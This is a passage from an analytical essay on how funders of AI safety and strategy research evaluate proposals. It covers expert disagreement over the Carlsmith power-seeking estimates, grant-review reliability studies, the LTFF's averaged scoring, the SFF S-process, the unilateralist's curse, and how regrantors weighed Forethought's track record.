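| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
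| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Without the two reviewers who gave the lowest estimates, one of whom may have misread the last step, the highest is still about 190 times the lowest. The median of the twelve estimates is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%, so a funder's conclusion would depend heavily on how it combined them.

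Part of the spread comes from multiplying six numbers. Eli Lifland's answer is at most five times Ben Garfinkel's on each step, but his overall estimate is 75 times as high. Reviewers can therefore be fairly close on each step of an argument and still reach very different conclusions.

The reviewers agreed most about incentives and catastrophe. Ten of the eleven who gave a figure for incentives put it at 50% or higher, as did nine of the ten who gave one for catastrophe. Even here, they may have agreed partly because they had read Carlsmith's estimates before giving their own. Four of them gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner wrote beside his answer that Carlsmith's figure "seems right to me".

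Reviewers also drew opposite conclusions from some of the same considerations. Several discussed "warning shots", meaning smaller AI accidents that might alarm people into acting. Daniel Kokotajlo thought suitable warnings could fail to arrive in many ways, while the first anonymous reviewer expected them to help prevent the worst failures. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith argued at greater length about whether people could contain a misaligned system. Aschenbrenner compared it to a hostile state or a powerful company, which rivals keep in check. Carlsmith replied that people also keep one another in check, but this has not helped chimpanzees. Neither persuaded the other in their written exchange, and nobody could have settled the question with data in 2021.

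Some reviewers with very different estimates still thought well of the report. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called it "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" although his estimate was at least fifteen times Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner, whose estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's, found it extremely useful. Reviewers may be more polite when the author will read their answers, and two favourable opinions are too few to measure agreement. But these reviews suggest that experts can agree on whether strategy research is good while disagreeing about what it shows.

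Suppose Lifland and Garfinkel both reviewed a grant proposal to study how to stop AI systems from seeking power. They could agree completely about the researcher and the plan, yet one could still value success 75 times as highly as the other. A single score from each would mostly reflect their views on AI risk, not the merits of the proposal. The funder would do better to ask separately about the quality of the work and the importance of the problem.

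In 2023 Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. They answered alone, then discussed their forecasts on a shared platform. Their final median for the overall probability was 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the rest, giving disempowerment 5% where he gave it 40%. Multiplying their medians for the six steps gives 0.2% rather than 1%, so the result depended on how Good Judgment asked for it.

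Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the forecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their good record on short-term questions when judging one about 2070. A grant investigator who disagrees with an outside reviewer faces the same problem. Paying for more reviews doesn't remove it, because someone at the funder still has to decide how much to believe them.

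### How Open Philanthropy judged the AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. Entrants could write about the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2043, or the chance that losing control of AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply learn nearly all economically valuable tasks.

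The judges were all employees of Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one person's beliefs. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. An initial panel graded the essays blind, but only to remove entries not made in good faith. The judges then picked at least 24 finalists and six winners. Two-thirds of the weight went to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts involved.

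In the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), David Thorstad, who had given the lowest estimate in the Carlsmith reviews, asked for a broader judging panel. He argued that Open Philanthropy's views on AI were strong and unusual, and that groups of like-minded people tend to reinforce their own mistakes. Jason Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that staff might fail to recognise a good point made in an unfamiliar style. But the contest was meant to update the funder's thinking, and he thought an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view.

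Schukraft was right that only the staff could report what had changed their minds. Thorstad objected that a persuasive essay may not be correct, and the judging rules could not resolve that problem. Another commenter suggested getting around the disagreement by having Open Philanthropy commit to acting on a diverse outside group's judgement instead of its own, which would have been a much larger concession than adding a few judges.

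The contest received 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that a different panel could easily have made a different and reasonable choice. The judges were willing to reward an essay that disputed their concerns, since the winners included David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which the funder considered the best recent challenge to its views. The institute was already a grantee, as Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it the previous December.

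A reader asked how much the winning essays had affected Open Philanthropy. Schukraft replied that he would not interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton". This reply reported an intermediate result directly from the people the essays were meant to influence, which funders seldom get. It is unclear whether the essays were weak or the judges were hard to persuade.

### How far science reviewers agree

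Science funders can study disagreement more systematically because they have thousands of proposals and several scores for each. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from reviewers or chance. A reliability of 0.2 for a single score means differences between proposals account for only a fifth of the variation.

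Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already considered, 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The agency had funded half of them. New reviewers assessed the proposals following the agency's postal procedure. The Coles concluded that an equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25% to 30% of the agency's decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed about half, so the process was slightly closer to chance than to perfect consistency. Jonathan Cole thought this much disagreement was natural at the frontier of a science, where competent people disagree about what is worth doing. Competent people disagree in the same way about most AI strategy research.

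A more recent experiment found even less agreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments, and the result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. The researchers told Hamilton (2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*) that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores.

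In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017), from the same team, measured agreement before and after reviewers met, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels reviewing the same applications was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Reviewers had persuaded others on their own panel, but the panels had reached different conclusions. Agreement among advisers at the end of a meeting should therefore not reassure a funder unless the funder knows what each adviser thought beforehand.

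Some studies used only strong applications, which are harder to tell apart. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes an analysis of the full range of applications that found higher reliability than several earlier studies. The narrow range therefore probably explains some of the disagreement. But agreement was still low in another experiment, where 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had funded and half rejected.

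In the largest recent study, from Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications and published their methods before analysing the data. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at one funder to 0.29 at another. They cite a similar figure, 0.26, from *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), which studied 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. Since the results are similar across countries and decades, they are unlikely to be due to one badly run agency.

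Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. This may be because specialists noticed problems on which informed people differ, or because they received the most complex applications. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular proposals, rather than from some reviewers being harsher than others. Stable differences between reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for them would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining a proposal agreed slightly more, so a funder may gain more by paying for a careful reading than by looking for a more eminent reader.

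However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found very high agreement on proposals for European research fellowships and training, across several years and types of grant. The three researchers thought this might be partly because the proposals were all good, which can push scores close together. Among the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the closest scores across proposals but also the lowest reliability, because small disagreements were enough to change the proposals' order. Coefficient Giving may face the same difficulty, because it screens applicants before inviting full proposals.

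### How many reviewers are enough

A funder can reduce random disagreement by averaging more scores. Suppose a single score has a variance of 1, of which *r* comes from real differences between proposals and 1 − *r* from errors that are unrelated from one reviewer to the next. If the funder averages *k* scores, the first part stays the same and the second falls to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average, *R*, is the first part divided by the total. This simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

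*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, which is typical of the Norwegian results, combining the scores of two reviewers raises it to 0.33, and combining five raises it to 0.56. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, takes twelve reviewers. The four Norwegian funders averaged between 3 and 5 reviews per application and would have needed between 8 and 14 to reach that threshold.

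Few agencies could provide that many reviewers. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation on more than 80,000 applications that put the ideal number of reviewers per application at four, which even the NIH thought would be difficult to provide. If each reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.2, the average of four scores would have a reliability of 0.5. An AI strategy funder would have even more trouble, because it would soon run out of qualified people with no connection to the applicant. It could reserve extra reviewers for its largest grants.

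Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, which found no clear evidence that any training method worked. They consider clearer criteria and examples of what each score means somewhat more promising, but expect only small improvements from them.

The formula also counts all agreement among reviewers as information about the proposal, even when they agree because they share a mistake. This matters especially in a small field. Suppose again that reliability is 0.2 for one reviewer, but that half of this comes from a preference all the reviewers share, such as favoring applicants who worry about the same risks as they do. With twelve reviewers the formula still gives 0.75, but only half of that, 0.375, reflects the quality of the proposals. With a thousand reviewers reliability would be almost perfect, and about half of the variation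 in the average scores would still be due to the shared preference.

High agreement among reviewers could mean that they are accurate or that they all learned about AI from the same people. This is one reason to value a reviewer like Thorstad, who rejected steps in Carlsmith's argument that most others accepted. He may be wrong, but he is unlikely to make the same errors as Kokotajlo. The same problem arises between funders that rely on the same advisers.

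A funder short of reviewers might use language models, which can produce more reviews at almost no cost. But twelve reviews from one model would not be as useful as reviews from twelve people, because they come from the same training and are likely to share many errors. They could agree closely while all overrating a well-written proposal with a poor plan. Using several different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Before relying on a model, a funder could have it score old proposals and compare the results with scores from people who had not seen its answers. Even a close match would show only that the model could replace a typical reviewer, who is not very reliable.

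### Whether high scores predict good work

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which research will succeed. The best-known test of whether their scores predict success is a 2015 paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with annotations. Li and Agha examined about 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores consistently led to more publications and citations, and many people thought this vindicated peer review.

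Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much less encouraging conclusion. Li and Agha had included many grants with scores that would no longer win funding, so Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants ranked in the best 20%, which is roughly where the NIH now has to choose. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that went on to be in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

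The two findings are compatible because reviewers can tell a strong application from a weak one but are poor at ranking the strong ones, except perhaps at the very top, where grants in the best 2% received more citations than the others. Reviewers also agree more often about what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for more than 80% of the weaker applications but only about a third of the best ones, whatever the reviewers' expertise. Part of this gap arises because the range of scores above the funding line was much narrower than the range below it.

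Neither analysis of NIH grants includes the applications the NIH rejected, which is a serious gap. Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific value, and using them may have made the scores look more predictive than they were. Newer papers tend to receive more citations, and newer grants tend to have better scores because funding has become more competitive, so better scores would go with more citations even if reviewers had no foresight.

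These results probably overstate how well reviewers can judge AI strategy research. The NIH reviewers were predicting output, but the funder of a strategy report also wants to know whether the report will lower a risk. A specialist can still help the funder avoid paying for a study that repeats old work, rests on a technical mistake or could not answer its own question. But if three good proposals remain and the funder can afford only one, the difference between average scores of 5.8 and 5.6 is a very weak reason to choose between them.

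## How several opinions become one decision

A funder that asks six people about a proposal has to use their opinions to decide whether to fund it and how much to give. It can require everyone to agree, average their scores, or let any one person commit money. Given the same opinions, a funder could choose a different project under each rule. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes mostly small grants for work on risks from AI and other possible catastrophes, averages scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and sometimes other donors, comes much closer to letting one enthusiast decide.

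### The averaged vote

LTFF managers reject about 40% of applications at a first sorting. Each remaining application is assigned to one manager, the principal investigator, who may interview the applicant or consult an expert. The investigator then writes a short assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. The other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund compares the mean with a threshold. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose team had earlier made grants through the LTFF, uses the same method. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a likely threshold of 2.5 to 3.

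Because the scale includes negative scores, one manager who strongly objects can stop a grant that four colleagues like, even without a formal veto. Suppose four managers score a project +4. If a fifth thinks it is useless and gives it 0, the mean is 3.2 and the project passes, but if the fifth thinks it would do serious harm and gives it −5, the mean falls to 2.2 and the project fails.

The investigator has even more power, because the others read that person's assessment before they score. Suppose the investigator gives an application 4, and the other four managers would each have given it 2 on their own. The mean of those independent scores is 2.4, just too low. But if the assessment moves each of the four halfway towards the investigator's score, they all give it 3, the mean is 3.2 and the fund makes the grant. The scores are also closer together, so the managers appear to agree more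 than they did before reading the assessment.

More generally, if *n* people score and everyone but the investigator moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the investigator's score, the investigator's opinion makes up this share of the mean:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*w*) / *n*

If four of five reviewers move their scores halfway toward the fifth's, the fifth reviewer's original score has a 60% weight in the average, compared with 20% if nobody moves. If the reviewers' original errors were independent and equally large, the average is then only as accurate as an average of two and a half independent scores.

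Some of this movement is reasonable. The investigator may have called a reference or found that somebody has already done the proposed study, and the other managers should change their minds when they learn this. But they also adopt the investigator's mistakes. A fund could separate the facts from the mistakes by showing managers the facts, collecting their scores, and only then revealing the investigator's verdict.

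The threshold depends on how much money is available. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and funding for this kind of work shrank, the LTFF raised its threshold so much that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below it. Managers seldom base their scores on a calculation. One guessed that colleagues explicitly estimated costs and benefits for 5% to 20% of grants. Another compared each application with an imagined grant that was barely worth making.

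### What happened when applications quadrupled

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021 while also working at Open Philanthropy, caused much of this growth by letting people apply at any time instead of in three rounds a year. When she announced in 2023 that she was stepping down, she still thought the change had been worth it because it brought in good proposals that other funders did not see. But she thought the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable.

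The LTFF's managers were part-time, usually working three to ten hours a week, and there were nine of them in mid-2023. EA Funds, the organisation that runs the LTFF, had one full-time employee. If all nine managers had spent all those hours on evaluation, they would have had about one and a half to five hours between them for each application, to cover both the investigation and the other managers' reading and scoring.

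By then most applications went to only one manager, and Bergal gave them a second look. In practice, the LTFF had mostly replaced its averaged vote with an investigator and an approver, as at Coefficient Giving, but with much less time for each grant. Bergal said the culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She spent far more time on an application when its evaluator was new, which limited how much new managers helped.

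Between January 2022 and April 2023, applicants waited a median of 29 days for an answer, but a few waited far longer, and the fund could not reliably meet urgent deadlines. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants so managers could spend the time on applications. She hoped they would publish their reasoning voluntarily, but they mostly did not.

Bergal had no particular reason to think the fund was choosing worse grants, but without outcome metrics she would have struggled to notice if it was. A former manager who replied to her was more worried about who received the money. The manager thought that busy people with little supervision were giving it mainly to people in their existing social circles, and that the fund should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal's suggestions included appointing a full-time chair, returning to rounds, and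 turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors, which would have ended the averaging.

### How the S-process works

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts two ways of giving money away. A donor can choose a foundation and defer to it on the details. Alternatively, the donor can choose several recommenders, ask what each would do with every possible budget, and give the most to those who make the best case. The main example of the second approach is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, short for "simulation process".

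An application first goes to "speculators", people who can make quick grants before the main round. In 2024 an applicant needed at least $10,000 from them to be sure of a place in that round. If the recommenders later value a speculator's grants, the speculator gets the money back, or more. Speculators therefore get unusually quick feedback for grantmakers, but the repayment rewards them for predicting the recommenders' opinions rather than for choosing projects that turn out well.

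Each recommender then draws a marginal value function for every applicant they take seriously, a curve showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The recommenders meet several times to argue about the applicants they disagree on, and they can revise their curves until the last meeting ends. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much money each recommender controls. Finally, software cycles through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant they value most, given what each applicant has received so far.

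In an invented example with turns of $50,000, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, consider three applicants: a study of AI chips, a study of treaties, and a fellowship for officials. The table gives the value each recommender puts on each project's first, second and third $50,000.

| Project | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chip study | 9, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Treaty study | 7, 4, 1 | 6, 5, 1 |
| Fellowship | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 4, 0 |

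Suppose the donor gives each of them $150,000 to assign in turns, $50,000 at a time, and Ana goes first. She funds the chip study, which she values at 9, and Ben funds the fellowship, which he values at 10. Ana then funds her best remaining option, the treaty study, which she values at 7. Ben adds a second $50,000 to the treaty study, Ana adds a second to the chip study, and Ben adds a second to the fellowship. Each project ends up with $100,000, including the fellowship that Ana considers worthless.

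If the donor trusts Ana more and gives her $200,000 and Ben $100,000, the chip study receives $150,000, the treaty study $100,000 and the fellowship $50,000. Ana could also get this result with equal budgets by lying. If she says the treaty study is worth nothing, Ben pays for all of it and has less left for the fellowship, while she spends her whole budget on the chip study.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this temptation as a recommender in 2021. Several people often wanted to fund the same organisation, and whoever paid for it had less to spend on other favourites. He believed everyone tried to be honest. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, about a newer system that uses the S-process with several donors, he argues that attempts to game it would be obvious to the other participants. This is plausible in a small group that discusses its numbers, but Ana's lie would be hard to distinguish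 from a low opinion of treaties.

### Separate tracks

In 2024 the fund split its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three. The Freedom Track gave extra attention to preventing AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track to using AI to help people with little power. The organisers also added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves averaged everyone else's. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), recommendations in the round totalled $19 million, including $1.7 million from the simulated participant.

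The following year the total rose to $34.3 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the organisers had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend between $2 million and $4 million each, but the Freedom Track recommended $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. An applicant's prospects can therefore depend heavily on how much the donor decides to trust each recommender, which nobody knows when applying.

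Two of the 2025 recommendations look as if they came from opposite rules. The recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track and none from the simulated average. GovAI's was $756,000, with $431,000 from the simulated average and nothing from the Main Track. A few people seem to have strongly favoured the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while many seem to have thought fairly well of GovAI.

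But members of a track that gave an applicant zero may still have valued the project. As with Ana and Ben, they may have spent nothing because someone else had already paid. Readers would need to see the curves to tell the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publish their initial and final curves if they protect the privacy of others, so a willing group could show what its members thought and how much the discussions changed their views.

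Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, the Main Track again has six recommenders and a budget of $10 million to $20 million. The other two tracks have three recommenders each, with $2 million to $4 million. Separate rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. A speculation grant still guarantees an application a place, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add applications without one, though they rarely do. They must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, but need not evaluate them all.

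### What recommenders have time to do

Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, compares assessing applications to blitz chess. He had well over 100 to assess, and his decisions directed about $1 million. He read most of them once, decided they were unlikely to reach his bar and moved on. Even for those he investigated further, he rarely had more than an hour on the phone. He was most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a major accomplishment. He admits this favoured insiders, and he doubted that he had corrected for it enough.

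The specialised tracks made this worse, because Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two other people. More recommenders bring more perspectives, but if each has to skim every application, they may not know any one applicant well. Averaging twelve quick impressions may not make up for that, particularly if all twelve rely on the applicant's reputation.

The shape of the curves can also distort the result. In 2021 a recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. By default the value fell in a straight line. If an applicant could plausibly spend $1 million, a further dollar at $500,000 was therefore still worth half as much as the first, while for an applicant who asked for $100,000, further money was worth nothing beyond that amount. Mowshowitz publicly pointed out that this rewarded large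 requests. Three years later he saw many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent.

By 2024 recommenders could draw curves with several straight segments, which let them give the first $100,000 a high value and everything after it almost none. Mowshowitz marked down requests that seemed too large for the applicant. He thinks that asking for more still helps on average, though less than it used to, and that it backfired with at least one recommender.

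*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by Zach, one of the six Main Track recommenders in the latest round, gives a harsher account. Organisers asked the recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each, which comes to about 20 seconds per application. Zach does not think he read any application in full. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of the curves after Zach objected. A recommender who thought he might be that colleague said the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism.

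Ethan, who runs the company that operates the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of roughly 200 applications and had divided up the closer investigations. Zach still guessed, without offering any measurement, that the grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money. His more useful point is that a curve may not represent what its author believes, in which case the software will produce a decision that nobody intended.

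### Three rules, three winners

Suppose the donor in the earlier example has only $50,000 and can fund one project. The table shows the values Ana and Ben put on the first $50,000, assuming they use the same scale.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip study | 9 | 5 | 5 | **7** | 9 |
| Treaty study | 7 | 6 | **6** | 6.5 | 7 |
| Fellowship | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | **10** |

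A donor who wants consensus can compare the lowest score each project received and choose the project whose lowest score is highest, which is the treaty study. A donor who averages the scores would choose the chip study, and one who follows the single most enthusiastic reviewer, or champion, would choose the fellowship.

The best rule depends on why Ana and Ben disagree. Averaging their scores loses much of what Ben knows if he has watched the fellowship's director train officials and Ana has only skimmed the application. But if Ben has misread the budget, the champion rule funds the fellowship because of his mistake.

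When reviewers differ only because of random error, following the highest score leads funders to overrate projects. Suppose six reviewers judge a project, and each one's estimate is the true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer is right on average, but the highest of the six scores is too high by an average of 1.27 standard deviations because it comes from the reviewer whose error most favored the project.

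A single reviewer, as in the earlier example, has a 16% chance of approving a project that falls one standard deviation below the bar. With six reviewers, there is a 65% chance that at least one approves it, but less than a 1% chance that their average score reaches the bar. Requiring all six to agree would mean rejecting many good projects, since they would unanimously approve a project one standard deviation above the bar only 35% of the time.

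A funder could correct for the upward bias by subtracting 1.27 from every highest score. The corrected scores would be right on average, but each would still be only about as accurate as the average of two or three reviewers' scores. A funder that pays for six opinions and uses only the highest therefore wastes much of the information they contain, unless the reviewer who gave the highest score knows something the others do not.

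The S-process is less risky than a simple rule of this kind. Recommenders have limited budgets, so money they give to a favourite can't go to their next choice. They also hear objections before they commit. But even with a limited budget, a person who ranks 200 applications will tend to put the ones they have overrated near the top. Funders that average scores also overrate the projects they select, though by less.

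The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts these errors deliberately. It says its system generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender, so its list does not represent the group's average opinion. This suits hits-based giving. ARPA-E's program directors had a similar preference, but they read several outside reviews before deciding, while a recommender with 200 applications may have read no outside reviews.

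### The unilateralist's curse

The champion rule is more dangerous when a project could do harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. If each member of a group can take an action alone, and all of them want to do good but misjudge its value in different ways, the action is taken whenever the most optimistic member favors it. The group will then act more often than it should, even if each person is careful.

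Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all ten decline is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the project has about a 40% chance of finding a backer. Good projects also benefit from having many potential funders. If each of the ten has a 30% chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is about 97%.

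Having ten funders instead of one therefore raises the good project's chance of being funded by 67 percentage points and the harmful project's by 35. If the two kinds of project are equally common, having ten funders is worthwhile as long as the harm from a harmful project is less than about 1.9 times the benefit from a good one. If there are ten good projects for each harmful one, the limit rises to about 19 times. The case for many independent funders is therefore fairly strong for most AI strategy research, where the most likely failure is a report that nobody uses. It is much weaker for a project that could speed up dangerous AI development or provoke a bad law, because the damage could be far larger than the benefit of an ordinary good grant.

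The calculation also assumes that the funders make mistakes independently. If all ten follow one adviser, the harmful project has only a 5% chance of being funded, but the good one's chance falls back to 30%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity". People in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, for example by talking to the others first or by deferring to what the group would decide. A funder learns something about a proposal from finding that nine others declined it, but very little from their silence if they never saw it.

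Although Mowshowitz thinks society is generally too reluctant to let people act, he was worried in 2021 because a recommender who thought a project was terrible had no more effect on the calculation than one who thought it was mediocre. The LTFF's scale handles strong objections better, since a −5 can cancel out several colleagues' enthusiasm. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see, and funding the projects most of them wanted before dividing up the rest of the money.

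Recommenders had some informal ways to object. They could try to persuade the champion, and several organisations that some people had wanted to fund received nothing after others called them harmful. In extreme cases, they could issue an ultimatum. At first, any recommender could also keep a grant off the public list, but could not stop the payment. They unanimously gave up that power because they did not want silence to look like approval.

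The fund now puts an asterisk beside a recommendation if a recommender wants to disown it publicly, and two if more than one does. In 2025 a company called Ovelle Bio received two asterisks and a recommendation of $667,000. The asterisks show other donors that some recommenders objected, but they do not reduce the amount. Tallinn can still adjust the final grants or give less money to a recommender he distrusts, so the S-process, unlike a group of ten separate foundations, has someone who can stop a payment.

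A stricter safeguard is to require a second backer. In the example with ten funders, this would cut the harmful project's chance of being funded from 40% to 9%, and the good project's from 97% to 85%. Funders could apply the rule only to proposals that somebody has flagged as dangerous, so that a harmless project that seems unlikely to succeed would still need only one backer.

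## Track record and reputation as evidence

An evaluator who has 200 applications to read or does not know the subject will often judge the applicant instead of the proposal. Funders use the phrase "track record" for three different kinds of evidence about the applicant: finished work the evaluator has read, influence on what other people think or do, and endorsement by people the evaluator trusts.

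Finished work gives the best evidence of whether an analysis is right. A reader of a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power can check whether the conclusion follows, whether the authors describe their sources accurately, and whether they answer the obvious objections. The reader still cannot find out how likely such a coup is. But a research group that reasoned carefully in its last three reports will probably do so in the next one.

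Influence is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the readers. Suppose half of all strategy reports reach the right conclusion. If readers respond mainly to clear writing, they might adopt 60% of the right reports and 40% of the wrong ones. An adopted report then has a 60% chance of being right, only slightly better than the 50% for all reports. If readers check the work, and still adopt 60% of the right reports but only 10% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 86%. A funder should therefore ask who adopted a report and whether they were able to check it.

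The value of an endorsement depends on what the endorser knows. A former colleague may know that the applicant checks every figure, which an outsider could not learn from the published report. But an endorser may be repeating what someone else told her, and then the evaluator learns nothing new by asking her.

### Why regrantors backed Forethought

Forethought, which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-founded in mid-2024, had less than two years of its own track record when five Manifund regrantors gave it $365,000 in February 2026. According to its funding proposal, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, it had published more than 20 papers in its first year, so regrantors had plenty of work they could judge directly.

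Nanda, who gave $200,000, wrote that he had not engaged much with the papers, which had little bearing on his own research. He called the grant "less a personal endorsement based on an inside view" than something that seemed obviously reasonable. Several people he respected thought well of Forethought, as did important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also heard good things about it when he asked Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which recommends grants to donors. More than half of the $365,000 therefore depended largely on other people's endorsements.

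Nanda added that the track record of "this kind of work", meaning high-level strategic thinking in general, seemed fantastic to him, but he gave no examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of the Carlsmith report, praised Forethought as a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and to an Open Philanthropy research team. Such comparisons help when a group is too new to have much of a record, but they tend to make it look better than they should, because people remember the strategy research that mattered and forget the rest.

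Perez, who credited Forethought with giving him new research topics, is a much better witness to its influence than Forethought itself, and he can check at least some of what he reads. But a report can raise a good question and answer it wrongly. Alexandra Bates, who gave $50,000, came closest to judging the finished work when she called it some of the best AI futurism and strategy research, though she didn't mention a particular paper. The other two regrantors published no reasons. None of the five publicly explained why they thought a specific claim in Forethought's papers was correct.

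A commenter called Serhat did examine particular claims. One of the papers is about whether AI progress would accelerate explosively once AI can automate AI research. According to Serhat, its estimates of a key parameter for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the threshold for an explosion. He also objected to its use of the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. Honest researchers should report how uncertain they are, so a wide range does not make the paper bad. But a funder who knew only that the paper was influential would not know how uncertain its conclusion was.

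The evidence Forethought gives of its success is mostly about influence. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, in which extreme concentration of power comes second. An interview with MacAskill has had 140,000 views on YouTube, and Forethought says its research led to the creation of a venture capital fund. The ranking is the strongest evidence of the three, because 80,000 Hours had to compare Forethought's argument with the case for other problems. The views show only that people were interested. Serhat asked what independently verifiable outcome would show that the research was working, and which findings would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Any strategy group would find the first question hard, but could answer the second before starting a project.

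Readers can also easily count the same endorsement more than once. Longview's good opinion of Forethought appears in Nanda's reasons, in a testimonial from a Longview programme officer, and in Forethought's statement that Longview had evaluated and endorsed it. All three could come from one investigation.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund gave as its reasons

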